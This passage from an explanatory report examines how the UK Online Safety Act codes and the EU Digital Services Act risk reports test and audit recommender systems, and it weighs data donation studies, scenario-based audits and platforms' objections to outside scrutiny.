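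The advice is in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a draft that combines the existing code with planned amendments. The measure on recommenders, ICU E1, is part of the existing code. It applies to services of any size that test recommenders on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm. The nine include terrorism, hate, harassment, and encouraging suicide or serious self-harm.

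Such a service should find out whether a proposed change would expose British users to more illegal content than the existing version. During the test, it counts the items that moderators identify as illegal after a complaint, or as breaking an equivalent rule of the service. For each item, it records the number of views and the number of different users who saw it. The test has to last long enough for complaints to arrive.

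Suppose the imaginary app compares two equal groups, and moderators confirm that 40 videos are threatening. If the group with the old comment weight saw these videos 30,000 times and the group with the heavier weight saw them 36,000 times, the heavier weight raised exposure to them by 20%. A complaint from either group is enough to count a video's views in both, which makes this comparison fairer than counting each group's complaints.

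The company should also keep a log of every such test, with a description of each version, its safety results and the decision about which one to launch. Staff who develop recommenders should consult this log before making later changes. The log would include several of the records an outsider needs, but the code provides only for the company's own staff to see it, so Ofcom would have to request it.

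The measure covers only illegal content, so a feed of lawful quarrels, or of permitted videos about sadness, would not affect the results. It also misses illegal videos that nobody reports, and extremist videos are unlikely to be reported if the new ranking sends them mainly to people who like them. Like any test on part of the audience, it reveals little about what creators will make after the launch. It doesn't apply to changes large enough to require a new risk assessment, or to systems that recommend only products or accounts to follow.

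Under the code, large services (those with more than 7 million monthly British users) and services with several kinds of risk should also track new kinds of illegal content and unusual increases in illegal content after launch. Large services with several kinds of risk should have an internal team check independently that their safety measures keep working.

The code isn't mandatory. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* explains that a company that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with the corresponding duties, while one that chooses other methods has to show that they work as well. This gives companies certainty, but it also lets a company comply while missing a harm that the code doesn't cover. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objected that the code doesn't always require even the largest and riskiest companies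 to include the results of product tests in their risk assessments.

### What Ofcom found in companies' assessments

In December 2025 Ofcom published *Online Safety Risk Assessments*, a review of 104 risk assessment records from the first year of the new duties. Ofcom told companies to cover every kind of illegal and harmful content, analyse their features better, use relevant evidence and show why they were confident in their safeguards.

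Several companies had not explained how they would monitor whether their measures kept working, according to *Ofcom publishes first post OSA assessment of the tech sector*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. Many had not named a senior person responsible for the assessment. Companies had also often dealt only briefly with risks from design, such as algorithms that make harmful content more visible.

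The lack of monitoring plans is a serious weakness. If a company wrongly rates a risk as low and has no plan to measure it again, nobody will learn of the mistake until the harm becomes obvious. But a missing plan doesn't prove that a company does no monitoring, since some may measure a great deal and document it poorly.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention and online safety charity, asked in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) why Ofcom was failing to act when the regulator itself still had "outstanding concerns" about several companies' assessments. On 1 April 2026, Ofcom formally asked 30 companies to submit more than 70 updated assessments, covering 43 services, by the end of July (*Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment duties*).

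In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the children's safety duties, which found no significant change in how much harmful content children saw. This doesn't show that the duties had no effect, because exposure might have risen without them, and Ofcom has no holdout group of children whom the law doesn't cover to compare against.

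On 16 November 2026 the government put amendments to Ofcom's online safety codes before Parliament, including a measure to keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while moderators assess it. If neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the amended codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later (Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*).

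### What the 2026 EU reports contain

Platforms publish their EU risk assessments and audits towards the end of each year. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed those available by 1 December, when some were still missing. They conclude that the documents address only how companies perform against the risks listed in the Digital Services Act, not whether companies are keeping users safe.

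The reports contain more about children and generative AI than before. Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added risks from people using AI when they are thinking about suicide. These additions show that a yearly assessment can correct an incomplete list of harms, but listing a harm doesn't mean that anyone has measured it.

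Many of the numbers describe what a company did rather than what users saw. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about three-quarters of AI-generated videos if there were 100 million, but less than 8% if there were a billion. The removal counts that TikTok cited as evidence about repeated videos have the same weakness. TikTok could instead draw a random sample of views and report what share were of AI-generated videos without a label.

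Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can give a bad rating to the platform that pays it, but a bad rating doesn't by itself make the platform change. Because the rating concerns compliance with a duty, it also doesn't measure how many children visited the site.

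If platforms published the results of yearly holdouts, as Moehring and colleagues propose, readers would have evidence about outcomes as well as procedures.

### Donated viewing histories

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the platform's cooperation. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their own records from a platform, and in a data donation study they request that copy and give it to researchers. Unlike a scripted account's history, the copy records what a real person saw, including on a phone.

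For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2024), Savvas Zannettou and colleagues recruited 347 TikTok users, who donated records covering 9.2 million recommended videos. Average daily use rose the longer people had been on TikTok, but the attention they paid to the videos stayed about the same. People were also more likely to like videos from accounts they followed.

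The rise in use is consistent with a recommender that gets better at holding people's attention, but the choice of participants could also explain it. Someone who got bored with TikTok and deleted it is unlikely to join a study of TikTok users. The participants are therefore disproportionately people whose use has grown, so average use would rise even if the recommender had no effect. The study also had no comparison group with a different recommender.

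Although such a study covers millions of videos, its sample for estimating how many people have a problem is only the 347 donors. If a problem affects 1% of users, a random sample of 347 has about a 3% chance of including nobody affected, and that chance rises to 71% if the problem affects one user in a thousand. Donors also aren't a random sample, and people whose histories are full of videos about self-harm may be less willing than others to donate them.

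The records can also be incomplete, as Mosnar and colleagues found when they requested their test accounts' data from TikTok. A user's history doesn't normally show which experimental version of the recommender they had, so researchers can't use it to compare the old and new rankings. They could make that comparison if a platform supplied this information through Article 40.

### Audits built around a scenario

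An outsider who collects data without a specific question may find only that feeds differ. Meßmer and Degeling propose organising the whole audit around a risk scenario, of the same kind that the imaginary company could use to choose its measures. The auditor first studies the platform and decides whom to involve, then writes and ranks scenarios, chooses and carries out measurements, and finally publishes a report detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Using the same scenario each year, or on several platforms, makes the results comparable.

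With the heavier comment weight, a teenager who often comments might see quarrels in more than 20 of 100 videos and start losing sleep. An auditor could use scripted accounts to check whether the recommender can produce such a feed, and donated histories to check whether any donors have one. The platform's own data would show how many teenagers do. The auditor could then survey teenagers about their sleep, but would need random assignment to show that the ranking was the cause.

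This approach makes it harder for a company to pass an audit with vague assurances, which Meßmer and Degeling call "audit-washing". But an auditor has time to test only some scenarios, and each one covers a particular kind of person and harm. Finding no harm in the feeds of English-speaking teenagers, for example, doesn't show that the feeds of Portuguese-speaking adults are fine. Choosing scenarios together with the people affected, as Meßmer and Degeling suggest, reduces this problem, but those people may not know about every harm either.

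### Platforms' objections

Companies object to outside scrutiny on several grounds, and some of the objections have merit.

The simplest objection is that audits, long holdouts and detailed records take staff time that a company could spend on fixing problems. The EU partly answers this by limiting its heaviest duties to very large platforms, and the British measure on recommender tests applies only to companies that already run such tests and so have most of the data. The objection is stronger for smaller services. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that critics of the British law complain of a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. For a forum with no personalised feed and a few thousand members, a formal assessment could easily cost more than the harm it prevents.

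The privacy objection is serious, because a viewing history can reveal a person's health, sexuality or politics, even without a name attached. When the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data, TikTok replied that relaxing its safeguards could conflict with EU data protection law. But outsiders often don't need individual histories. For example, to check the company's figure for the share of viewers who get more than 20 quarrels in 100 videos, an auditor can run the calculation on the company's own secure system and take away only the result. Studies of individual feeds need more detailed data, and it is reasonable to demand vetting and strict security for them.

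Companies also say that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people manipulate the ranking. A spammer, for example, would like to know the threshold at which a detector of fake comments reacts. But this is mainly a reason to keep such details from the public, not from regulators. The Act lets companies remove confidential information from their public reports as long as they give the authorities the full version. The Commission keeps secret how it tests TikTok's feed for a similar reason. X has published code for its feed, so some secrets may also matter less than companies suggest.

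The objection about unclear standards is probably the best one. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, review criticism that the EU Act gives an open-ended list of systemic risks without defining the term. This keeps the law flexible but leaves its meaning open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms. It can even be unclear whether a company has to assess one recommender or the whole platform. A company that can't tell what assessment is sufficient may write hundreds of cautious pages to protect itself.

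Regulators can reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date and would encourage companies to test only what the rules mention. More specific guidance also takes time, because Ofcom, in an explanation Smith quotes, has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and let companies respond before it decides. Guidance does seem to influence what companies write, since most of them now compare themselves with the Commission's guidelines on minors.

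Regulators could remove much of the uncertainty without listing every harm. They could say which changes to a ranking need an assessment before launch, such as any that alter more than a stated share of what people see. They could also require companies to state in advance what result would make them stop, and to report afterwards what they measured. A company would still choose its own measures, but an outsider could tell whether it had kept to them.
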